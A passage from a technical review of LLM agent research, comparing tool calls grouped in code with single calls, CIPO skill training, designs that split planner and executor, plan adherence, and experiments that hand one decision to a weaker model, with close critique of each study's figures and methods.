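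*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares calling tools through code with ordinary structured calls across 14 models, using 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a long-running test of tool use. Code had no advantage on short chains of dependent calls, but its lead grew with the length of the chain and reached 18.8 percentage points for chains of at least 12 calls. The paper attributes this to the extra turn with the model that every structured call requires. Even a small risk per turn could produce such a gap, since a 1.7% chance of error on each of twelve turns would cause about 19% of otherwise successful runs to fail.

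### Learning when to group calls

Giving an agent both options may not be enough. When Du and colleagues let a trained Qwen3-8B choose between single calls and code blocks, it scored 26.85%, compared with 33.33% when it had to put every call in a code block. They think the extra choice was too much for a small model.

*CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to choose between single tools and "skills", which are fixed sequences of tools that an agent can run with one call. In a pilot study of moments when an agent could use either, the skill led to a better result in 37% of cases and the single tool in 21%, while the rest were about equal. A fixed preference for either would therefore often be wrong. Agents with ordinary training used skills about equally often whether the skill was better, worse or about the same.

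CIPO builds its skills from records of successful runs. A program finds the two tools most often used one after the other and joins them, then repeats this up to 50 times, which can build sequences of up to six tools. One skill lists the files in a folder and then reads one of them. The agent has to supply any argument that the program can't take from an earlier result, such as which pages of a document to read. If a tool fails, the skill stops and returns its results so far, and the agent can carry on with single tools.

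The training builds on a common method called GRPO, in which a model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. CIPO adds a direct comparison:

1. The model makes two ordinary attempts at a task.
2. In each attempt, the program finds the first moment when the model could have used a skill instead of a single tool, or the reverse.
3. It returns to that moment, makes the other choice, and lets the model finish the task from there.
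4. It calculates the difference Δ between the reward for the new attempt and the reward for the original one.
5. It adds a bonus r to the new attempt's reward and subtracts r from the original's.

The bonus is r = 0.15 × Δ, limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose an agent runs the skill that lists a folder and reads a file, picks the wrong file, and ends with a reward of 0.5. In the new attempt, it uses the single tool that lists the folder, sees the file names, then reads the right file and gets a reward of 0.9. The difference in reward, Δ, is 0.4 and r is 0.06, so the rewards become 0.44 and 0.96. The model learns to prefer the single tool in similar situations. One pair is weak evidence because the attempts can also differ by chance after the switch, but these differences should even out over many tasks.

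Li and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on three benchmarks. The last row of the table covers only Toolathlon, a set of long tasks whose final state a program can check.

| Measure of success | Single tools, GRPO | With skills, GRPO | With skills, CIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, partial success counts | 26.7% | 29.3% | 36.5% |
| LLM judge, full success only | 19.6% | 21.4% | 27.7% |
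| Program checks the final state | 14.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |

The paper leads with the first measure, which is lenient. Its judge gives credit for partly completed tasks, and its instructions include being tolerant of small models. The check by program is much better evidence and shows a similar gain. In all three rows, adding skills to ordinary training raised success by two or three points, while training the choice raised it by another six to eight. (The agents with single tools also had different initial training, so the smaller gain is less certain.)

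CIPO reduced the number of decisions by only 15.5%, and skills accounted for about 15% of the decisions that remained, so it did not work by grouping as many calls as possible. Success rose as the limit on the number of joining tools went from 10 to 50, then fell at 100 and 200, when many skills overlapped. Each skill adds to the list the agent must choose from, so adding broad tools without removing narrow ones makes selection harder.

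### Which observations does the model need to see?

The number of tools seems to matter less than whether the agent can read a result before choosing a next step that depends on it. Du and colleagues instruct their agent to group calls when it can predict how data will pass from one to the next, and to call tools one at a time when it has to interpret a result or doesn't know what the output will look like.

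One can put this as a comparison of two risks. Let e be the chance that an extra turn with the model introduces an error, and let c be the chance that the model would correct the plan after reading the observation in a way that code written in advance would not. For accuracy alone, hiding the observation is worthwhile if

e > c

At the illustrative error rate of 1.7% per turn, grouping reduces failures only if reading the observation would prevent failure in fewer than about one run in sixty. Financial calculations often meet this condition because the code can handle the prices whatever they turn out to be. Web searches often don't, because the first page may show that the agent has been looking for the wrong thing. Grouping also saves tokens by hiding long observations, which can justify it even when the two risks are about equal.

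In the Airbnb question, the agent needs the column names to write the filter, so it should read the list of columns first unless it already knows them. The filter, the price lookup and the multiplication can then run in one block. The block could return the number of matching rows and the nightly price along with the total, which would add only a few tokens. If the model saw a nightly price of 2, or five matching rooms, it could still correct the mistake.

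A block of code that changes something needs more care, because the model may see a mistake only after the change has been made. In the AutomationBench task with three nearly identical sales deals, code could safely search for the deals and collect their details. If the same block also marked the first match as won, the agent would learn about the other two only afterwards, if at all. The agent should therefore read the list of matches before it writes the call that changes one of them.

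## Does accuracy rise when one component plans and another executes?

An agent benefits from reading a result only if it can still change its plan. This is easy in the ordinary loop, where one model reads every observation and chooses every call. Many developers instead divide the work between a planner and an executor. In controlled comparisons, the effect of this split on accuracy ranges from a gain of 26 percentage points to an average loss of 28. The results vary partly because "planner and executor" can mean quite different designs.

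### Three ways to use a plan

Suppose a planner has written four lines for the Airbnb question: open the listings, find the room, read its nightly price, multiply it by eight. A developer can use them in at least three ways:

- Plan in the prompt: an ordinary ReAct agent gets the four lines together with the question. It still chooses every call, and nothing stops it from skipping a line.
- Separate contexts: the planner sends one subtask, such as "read the nightly price", to an executor with its own prompt and history. The executor reports back, and the planner decides what to do next.
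- Enforced plan: an ordinary program keeps track of the plan and hands over one line at a time, so the agent can't start multiplying before the price step has ended.

An agent can ignore a plan in its prompt. When the planner and executor have separate contexts, the planner can leave out a detail that the executor needs, as happened with argument writers that saw only a subtask. A program that enforces a plan also carries out any mistakes in it, unless the model can revise the plan during execution. Some systems combine these designs, for instance by having a program pass subtasks to executors with separate contexts.

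### Agents often ignore the plan in their prompt

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared a ReAct agent that had no plan with the same agent when it first wrote a plan and then kept it in the prompt. They also wrote four programs, each of which enforces one pattern of planning:

- Fixed: the model writes a complete plan and follows it without changes.
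- Sequential: the model carries out one step, then revises the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and gives them to workers.
- Search: the model writes up to four competing plans and tries each one from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best run.

The tests used four benchmarks: ALFWorld's household games (134 tasks), WebArena's simulated websites (204), Mind2Web's larger set of website tasks (1,341), and SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix reported bugs in real software (500). The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over repeated runs. In the last column, the model chose one of the four patterns for each task and the program enforced it.

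| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced pattern | Model's choice, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) | 66.7% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) | 56.0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) | 5.1% |
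| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% (search) | 3.4% |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% (fixed) | 11.3% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 41.5% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) | 31.3% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) | 25.7% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) | 46.0% |
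| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 57.7% (search) | 40.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.8% (hierarchical) | 43.2% |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference. Success rose in six of the twelve rows and fell in the other six, and no change was larger than 4.4 points.

One reason may be that the agents often didn't follow the plan. Oota and colleagues wrote a program that matches the steps of a plan to the agent's actions. It counts a plan as followed if every step it can check appears in the planned order, even with other actions in between. The next table shows how often agents followed their plans by this measure, as a range across the three models.

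| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks. The lower bound is too high, because Gemma followed only 12.1% of its plans on SWE-bench.

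Some decline with plan length is inevitable, as it is with long chains of calls. If an agent followed each step 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would fully follow about 41% of plans with four or five steps and 17% of those with eight to ten. The decline on ALFWorld was much steeper.

These figures are rough. On a sample of 100 ALFWorld runs, the program agreed only modestly with two human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35, which suggests that it is hard to judge whether a free-form run has followed a plan.

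Departing from the plan is also not always a mistake. DeepSeek labelled at least 107 of its 134 ALFWorld plans "sequential", which by definition allows revision, but the program still counted a revision as a departure. DeepSeek followed 27% of its ALFWorld plans and completed 48% of the tasks, so many of its successful runs must have departed from the plan.

### What an enforced plan adds

Oota and colleagues report as their main result that enforcing a pattern raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The 0.48 was measured with a plan in the prompt and the 0.92 with search, so the two conditions differ in several ways.

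Search's score comes from picking the best of four patterns on the same tasks used to score them. An agent that had to choose its own pattern completed 72%. Search also makes several attempts at each task, averaging 3.3 for DeepSeek on ALFWorld. To check how much the extra attempts helped, Oota and colleagues ran the plan-free ReAct agent three times and let the same judge pick a run. DeepSeek then completed 52.6% of the tasks, and a perfect judge would have raised this to 60.0%. Extra attempts explain at most a third of search's 48-point lead over a single ReAct run.

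Repeated runs and a judge explain more of the gain from search for Qwen. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 53.5% to 66.4% with three ReAct runs and the judge, about half of the increase it achieved with search, which brought it to 79.6%. On SWE-bench, three ordinary runs with a judge did slightly better than search for both DeepSeek and Qwen.

The enforced fixed plan is a cleaner test of enforcement, since it adds neither extra attempts nor replanning. Compared with a plan in the prompt, it changed the success of DeepSeek and Qwen by between −10 and +8 points, with an average gain of only 1.4. Gemma gained 36 points on ALFWorld, 12 on SWE-bench and 10 on Mind2Web, but lost one on WebArena. Gemma had done very badly in the ordinary ReAct loop on ALFWorld, so the program may have helped mainly by running the loop for it. (The plans in the prompt were of several kinds, so even this comparison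 isn't exact.)

The hierarchical pattern provides the best evidence for enforced structure. It makes one attempt per task, and DeepSeek completed 84.0% of ALFWorld tasks with it, 36 points more than with a plan in the prompt. But it uses more model calls and tokens than ReAct, and Oota and colleagues did not test a single ReAct run with the same amount of computation.

Carrying out the plan probably doesn't explain why the hierarchical pattern works, either. On SWE-bench, where this pattern did best for all three models, DeepSeek planned an average of 13.7 subtasks and finished 2.0 before it ran out of steps. The program ensured that the subtasks came in the right order, but most never ran. DeepSeek completed its whole plan in 0.5% of the tasks, yet it fixed 44.2% of the faults.

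Plan quality hardly predicted success either. A judge (Gemma-4-26B, for the other two models' plans) scored each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcome. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's plans in the prompt averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, though search completed almost twice as many tasks. Qwen's search plans had the lowest average score of any pattern, 1.94, but the highest success rate. Within each pattern, the correlation between a plan's score and the outcome was never above 0.18. Most average scores were between 2.4 and 2.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with the outcome. A judge that reads only the plan also can't check what the plan assumes about the environment, such as whether a mug is in the cabinet.

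Oota and colleagues then asked whether different tasks need different patterns. Gemma's score on ALFWorld rises from 60.0% to 84.1% if a task counts as completed when any of the four patterns solves it, but this gives the agent four chances. Three runs of the hierarchical pattern alone, counted the same way, reached 81.3%. In every case they tested, running the best single pattern three times came within three points of combining all four, or did better.

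The models also showed no measurable skill at choosing a pattern, since their choices worked about as well as the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. Oota and colleagues write that the models' choices always did worse than the best single pattern, but in their results Gemma's choices on WebArena scored 43.2%, against 37.8% for the best single pattern.

### Separate agents on a phone

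The largest gain from splitting the work comes from a study of agents that operate Android phones. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested a system from the company Minitap, where several of them work. It divides each task among five model-based agents:

1. The Planner splits the goal into an ordered list of subgoals.
2. The Contextor records the current state of the screen.
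3. The Cortex reads the current subgoal and the screen, and decides what to do.
4. The Executor turns this decision into tool calls, such as a tap or some typed text.
5. The Orchestrator keeps track of the subgoals. If one fails, the Planner writes a new plan.

The system also has several checks, such as reading typed text back from the screen and inspecting the phone before declaring the goal complete. To separate the effect of these checks from that of the split, Favreau and colleagues built a version that keeps nearly all the checks but has one agent do all the reasoning. They ran each version twice on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, which uses real applications, and on 62 from MobileMiniWoB++, which has short interactions with simple web pages.

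| Version | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, with checks | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| One agent, with checks | 53.3% | 78.2% |
| One agent, without checks | 41.7% | 50.0% |

On AndroidWorld, replacing the five agents with one lowered the score by 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). On the short tasks, the single agent scored 8.1 points higher, though that difference could be due to chance, and the five agents cost $0.63 per task compared with $0.38 for the single agent.

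This is good evidence that splitting the roles helped on the longer tasks. It doesn't show that separating planning from execution was the reason, because the single-agent version merges all five roles at once. The Cortex, which chooses each action, is also closer to an ordinary ReAct agent than to an executor that only carries out a plan.

The plain single agent's failures make it even less clear why the five agents did better. Favreau and colleagues introduced separate agents to fix problems with long, cluttered contexts. But when they labelled the 105 failed runs of the plain single agent, which had no checks, only 12 had such problems, and none of those 12 involved planning notes cluttering the conversation. Misreading the screen (31 runs) and repeating the same failed action (20) were more common. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since a typical AndroidWorld task took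 the five agents 281 seconds and the plain single agent 137.

The paper's subtitle attributes a score of 100% on AndroidWorld to task decomposition. A later version with many other changes reached that score, with a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. It solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs. Favreau and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on this version, so nobody knows how much the split contributes to its score.

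### The same split on office software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, found much smaller effects. Their agent does office tasks by typing commands in a terminal, from which it can send requests directly to business software. They compared one such agent with a planner and an executor that used the same model and tools. The tasks came from ServiceNow (for managing IT services), GitLab (for software development) and ERPNext (for running a business).

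| Model | Platform | Tasks | One agent | Planner and executor | Cost, one agent | Cost, planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ServiceNow | 330 | 73.6% | 71.5% | $0.78 | $1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GitLab | 192 | 76.5% | 80.8% | $0.28 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ERPNext | 207 | 67.6% | 74.4% | $0.46 | $0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All | 729 | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 | $0.80 |
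| Claude Opus 4.6 | ServiceNow | 330 | 79.1% | 79.7% | $1.94 | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GitLab | 192 | 80.2% | 76.1% | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ERPNext | 207 | 76.8% | 79.7% | $0.72 | $1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All | 729 | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 | $1.41 |

Splitting planning from execution raised accuracy over all tasks by 2.1 points with Sonnet and 0.1 with Opus, and each overall score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The split lowered accuracy with Sonnet on ServiceNow and with Opus on GitLab. It raised the average cost by 43% with Sonnet and 16% with Opus. With Opus on ServiceNow, the split was slightly more accurate and cheaper, although Bechard and colleagues call the single agent consistently more cost-efficient.

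The most convincing gain is Sonnet's 6.8 points on ERPNext. The planner and executor completed 24 tasks that the single agent had failed, and the size of the net gain implies that they failed about ten that it had completed. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but this is the largest difference among six comparisons and each set-up ran only once. Thirteen of the 24 tasks were ones that Bechard and colleagues had labelled hard, in which several records depend on one another.

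Their planner explored the system before writing its plan, looking up which fields a record has and what they mean. This matters in ERPNext, where some field names are misleading. For instance, setting `so_required` to 1 allows invoices *without* a sales order. A planner that reads the field's description can warn the executor, while an agent that explores and acts at the same time is more likely to miss it. A single agent could also be told to explore before it changes anything, but Bechard and colleagues did not test this. They think Opus already does this kind of planning on its own, which would explain why it gained so little.

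### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

These results differ so much partly because some tasks are easier to divide than others. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. The design they call centralised, in which an orchestrator distributes the work and collects the results, is the closest to a planner with executors. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, and kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same.

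Centralised agents did best on financial analysis, scoring 80.8% higher than the single agent. On PlanCraft, a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every multi-agent design scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. These percentages are relative, so if the single agent completed 30% of the tasks, an 80.8% gain would raise that to about 54% and a 70% drop would lower it to 9%.

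A financial question may need one company's sales and another's costs, and two agents can look these up without seeing each other's results. In PlanCraft, each agent needs a record of what the others have done. A single agent already has that history in its context, while several agents have to use part of the fixed budget to message each other about it.

An orchestrator can catch some mistakes. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when an orchestrator checked their results.

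They also offer a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. The rule comes from a regression. If b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236b

This is zero at b ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. This threshold is uncertain because the term with b is no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for related measurements, and the whole regression explains only 37% of the variation in performance. On AndroidWorld, the split added 26 points even though the single agent with checks already scored 53.3%, which doesn't fit the rule. But unlike Kim and colleagues, Favreau and colleagues did not hold computation constant.

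In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on τ²-bench's simulated customer-service conversations. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a third agent gave advice on company policy. All three used the same model and shared an output-token limit based on what a single agent normally used.

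In the main analysis, which covers twelve combinations of model and type of customer service, the split lowered success by 28 points on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the split lowered success by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the split system at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This poor result may reflect flaws in this system rather than in the idea of splitting planning from execution. The orchestrator never saw the tools' schemas, so it had to order changes to the database without knowing which arguments the tools accept. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of these orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi report this problem and built a corrected version, but they did not rerun the full comparison. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer.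 In one case where the two systems tied, changing that model gave the split system a ten-point lead.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from splitting when the budget is fixed. The planner's message to the executor summarizes what the planner knows, so it can't contain more information about the task than the full history does. A single agent that used its whole context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a planner and executor, a point Yang and Shi take from earlier work. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so a split may still help.

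### Training the planner and the executor together

The planners in these comparisons followed a prompt. Other systems, such as α-UMi, train both the planner and the executor, and some try to teach the planner to write subtasks that its executor can carry out.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner on plans that another model derives from successful runs. A separate executor turns the plan into actions on a website. Bechard and colleagues based their split between planning and execution on this design. According to Oota and colleagues, the system completed 45.7% of WebArena tasks with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 48.2% with QwQ-32B. These scores are for the complete system, so they alone don't show how much the separate planner adds.

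Yang, Long and Chang (2026), in *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, train the planner and executor at the same time, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The planner reads the question and the tool schemas and writes a complete plan. The executor gets one subtask at a time, along with the schemas and the results of earlier calls, but not the question.

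In one example, a user named Jerry wants to add migraine to his medical profile and gives his password, `zxcvbn`. An untrained planner writes "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom." The executor needs a password to make the call, so it invents `password123`, and the call fails. After training, the planner includes the username, the symptom and the real password in the subtask.

The planner's reward has two parts. Let V be the set of argument values in the reference calls, and let k be the number of steps that the executor takes. Then

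reward = (number of values in V that appear in the plan) + (1/k) × (sum of the scores of the k steps)

A tool call scores 1 if the tool and all its arguments match the reference, and 0 otherwise. A text step is scored on how similar its meaning is to the reference. The executor has a separate reward for using the right format, providing arguments that fit the schema, and matching the reference calls.

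In the migraine example, the detailed plan would score 4, with 3 for the three values and 1 for the correct call, while the vague plan would score 0. Only the part of the reward for a correct call, which is at most 1, depends on what the executor does, although Yang and colleagues describe the planner as adapting to the executor's abilities. If a question has several values, the planner can earn more by copying them into the plan than by making the executor succeed.

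The tests used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and API-Bank, another collection of requests that need tool calls. The ablations below show what each role contributes. The single agent in the first row was trained with ToolRL, an earlier method.

| System | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained agent (ToolRL) | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Planner trained, executor frozen | 50.3% | 67.5% |
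| Planner frozen, executor trained | 53.3% | 73.0% |
| Both trained, but only the executor used | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| Both trained and used | 61.1% | 75.5% |

Training only one role gave worse results than training both, and on BFCL it also gave worse results than the single agent. An unsuitable planner can therefore lower accuracy. But most of the improvement came from the executor. When Yang and colleagues removed the trained planner and gave the task directly to the trained executor, accuracy fell by only about two points on each benchmark. On API-Bank, the percentages are consistent with a test of 597 requests, of which the system got 13 more right with the planner than without it.

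The average effect is small, but some individual effects are larger, and they go in both directions. On the part of API-Bank with the longest chains of calls, adding the planner raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.6%, and even a trained planner with a frozen executor reached 61.8%. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, however, the executor scored higher alone (20.5%) than with the planner (18.8%).

The complete system also made invalid calls less often than ToolRL, at 16.9% versus 30.5% on 150 API-Bank tasks. But it averaged only 1.04 calls per completed task, so these tasks involved almost no planning, and the planner could mostly just supply the right argument values. The executor might have found those values itself if it had been given the question, but Yang and colleagues did not test a split system whose executor sees both the subtask and the question.

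## Which decision costs the most accuracy when it is made badly?

In most of the comparisons so far, the planner and the executor ran on the same model, so we can't tell which needs the better model. Researchers test this with swap experiments, in which they give one of the decisions to a weaker model, keep a strong model for the others, and measure how many tasks the agent completes. In most of these experiments, a weak planner reduced the number of completed tasks the most, but "planning" covers different decisions in different studies.

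### What a swap measures

Cao and Liu built PSE to compare how much accuracy drops when planning, tool selection or argument writing is done badly. The control uses a strong model for all three decisions, and each of the three test versions gives one decision to a weaker model. Every version starts a task from the same state and then runs independently. If the weaker model writes a bad tool argument, the strong planner sees the result and may recover, so the final score reflects both the error and any recovery. UltraTool scores each decision in isolation, so it doesn't measure how an error affects later steps or whether the agent recovers.

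A swap shows how much worse the weaker model is at a decision, not how often that decision goes wrong. If the three decisions are independent and a task succeeds only when all three are right, the strong model completes 49% of tasks with the made-up numbers below.

| Decision | Strong model right | Weaker model right | Tasks completed after the swap | Tasks completed if this decision were always right |
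|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 90% | 60% | 32% | 54% |
| Selection | 90% | 80% | 43% | 54% |
| Arguments | 60% | 60% | 49% | 81% |

The swap suggests that planning matters most, but this developer would gain far more from better tool-call arguments. Both models write equally bad arguments, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the result. To decide what to improve, it is more useful to test the effect of replacing a decision with a better one. Swaps to a weaker model are more useful for deciding where to save money.

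### PSE: three Claude models on office tasks

Cao and Liu used 600 AutomationBench tasks, 100 for each of six business departments, and gave no partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strong model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced it for one decision at a time. The agent had up to 50 turns. A search returned up to ten tool descriptions, which stayed available for the rest of the run.

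| Decision given to the weaker model | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Opus 5.5 only) | 33% | 33% |
| Planning | 19% | 28% |
| Selection | 26% | 32% |
| Arguments | 23% | 30% |
| All (weaker model as a single agent) | 14% | 26% |

These figures come from the paper's table, but its running text gives different ones. In the text, Opus scores 0.29 and drops to 0.15 with Haiku as planner, a relative loss of 48.3%, compared with 20.7% for selection and 27.6% for arguments. The three losses rank in the same order in both places, but the paper doesn't explain why the figures differ. The table is probably more reliable, since its overall scores match the averages of its six departments. Sonnet is also missing from the text, so the text may describe an earlier round of runs.

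Each version ran only once per task. In the table, the agent solved 81 fewer tasks with Haiku as planner, 60 fewer with it as argument writer and 40 fewer with it as tool selector. The gap between planning and argument writing is 21 tasks, or 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the runs were independent. The standard error should be somewhat smaller because the versions ran on the same tasks. That gap alone would be weak evidence, but Haiku also did the most damage as planner in all six departments. Sonnet did the most damage as planner in four departments and did equal damage as planner and argument writer in the other two.

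The losses also overlap. When Haiku made only one of the three decisions at a time, the losses added up to 181 tasks, but replacing Opus with Haiku altogether lost only 115. Many of the same tasks must therefore fail whichever of the three decisions Haiku makes.

It isn't clear what the control was. Cao and Liu describe both an ordinary Opus agent and a version that divides the work among three copies of Opus, but the table has only one Opus row without extra instructions. If that row is the ordinary agent, some of each loss may come from dividing the work. That part is probably small, because the divided agent with Sonnet as tool selector completed only seven fewer tasks than the control.

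The main caveat is that this planner only writes search queries and decides whether to search, use a tool or finish, so the selector's choice of tool determines the next operation.

Mistakes in this narrow kind of planning would probably lower accuracy a lot, for three reasons. An agent can often correct a bad tool argument after reading an error message, but it can't correct a decision to finish. A bad search query can keep the right tool off the selector's list. The planner also acts on every turn, while the other two components act only when the agent uses a tool. Cao and Liu don't report how many failures came from each of these causes. Some failures may be formatting errors, since Cao and Liu counted invalid outputs as failures and let no other model repair them.

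### Instructions about the work

Cao and Liu also tested each model as a single agent with a library of tool descriptions and a workflow guide for the department, so the agent no longer had to search for tools.

| Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 53% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 38% |

Haiku with guidance on how a department works beat Opus without it. Cao and Liu conclude that planning depends heavily on this knowledge and that providing it is an easy way to improve agents.

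However, Cao and Liu built each library from the specifications of the same 100 tasks they tested, so it contained exactly the tools those tasks list. They say that no test labels leaked, but a list of the tools the test requires is already valuable information. Opus wrote the guides by condensing workflow descriptions, and they don't say where these descriptions came from. A fairer test would build the library and the guide from half of the tasks and use the other half for testing. The advantage may be realistic for a company that repeats the same few procedures every day, but an agent that handles new kinds of requests would probably gain less.

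The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the guide and how much from the library. Shepard and Salimans's hint sheets helped small models a great deal, so knowing the right tools may explain much of the gain.

The instructions cut Opus's lead over Sonnet from 43 completed tasks to 8, but its lead over Haiku only fell from 115 to 102. Unfamiliar workflows may explain why Sonnet trailed Opus, but they can't explain most of Haiku's weakness. In human resources, Haiku dropped from nine completed tasks to four, which contradicts the claim in the paper's text that it improved in every department.

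### Weak planners with strong executors

PSE separates tool selection from argument writing, but *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one executor. PEAR mainly tests how well agents resist attacks, but it also measures ordinary success on 84 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging, and calendar and email work. The planner, which can read the environment's state and the tool list, writes a plan. The executor makes the calls and reports back, and the planner can then revise the plan.

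Dong and colleagues tried 23 pairs of models and ran each pair five times. In three model families, they tested all four combinations of a stronger and a weaker model:

| Stronger and weaker model | Both strong | Weak planner | Weak executor | Both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 48.7% | 71.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 33.8% | 40.8% | 29.6% |
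| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |

The result is clearest for the GPT models, where a weak planner lowered accuracy by more than 21 points and a weak executor didn't lower it at all. When GPT-5-nano was the planner, accuracy was lower with the stronger executor than with GPT-5-nano as the executor, so a better executor didn't make up for the weak planner's plans.

With Gemini, the choice of model mattered a great deal in both roles. The weak planner lowered accuracy by about seven points more than the weak executor did, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. With DeepSeek, the choice of model made little difference in either role, perhaps because R1 and V3 were about equally good at these tasks. The Claude results can't show which role matters more because Dong and colleagues didn't test a weaker Claude planner with a stronger Claude executor.

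They also tested which component needs a memory of earlier steps, this time allowing more rounds between planner and executor. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 85.2% of tasks when both had a memory, 86.6% when only the planner had one, and 69.5% when neither did. They didn't test a system in which only the executor had a memory, so one memory may be enough, whichever component has it.

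### Size and training

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, made one component at a time larger instead of weaker. Their agent operates websites. At each step a planner updates the plan and sets a subgoal, an actor turns the subgoal into an action such as a click, and a memory manager supplies notes from earlier runs. The models had 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the largest option was Gemini 2.5 Pro. They fitted the success rate y to the size x of the component:

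y = α log(x) + β

The slope α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. If the logarithm is to base 10, as the size of the scores suggests, making the planner ten times as large adds 16 percentage points, and doing the same for the actor adds 12. By this measure the planner matters most, but the actor matters nearly as much.

These slopes are rough estimates. Enlarging all three components together gave a slope of 15.6, which is implausibly slightly lower than the slope for enlarging the planner alone. Google also hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its position on the line depends on a guess about its size.

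Wu and colleagues then trained only the planner by trial and error on 320 tasks, using another model to judge each complete run. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average success over nine groups of tasks rose from 27.4% to 35.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 12.4% to 24.0%. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer 8-billion-parameter model, went only from 35.2% to 35.8%, so training the planner does not reliably improve every model.

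Wu and colleagues also compared training the planner with training the actor or both. The percentages for four websites are consistent with a 169-task test in which the agent completed 81 tasks after planner training, 67 after actor training and 68 after joint training. More than half of the lead from planner training came from Amazon, where the agent completed eight more tasks than with either alternative. Joint training was also at a disadvantage because one set of weights had to learn both jobs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate weights might have worked better.

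### Giving the agent a better plan

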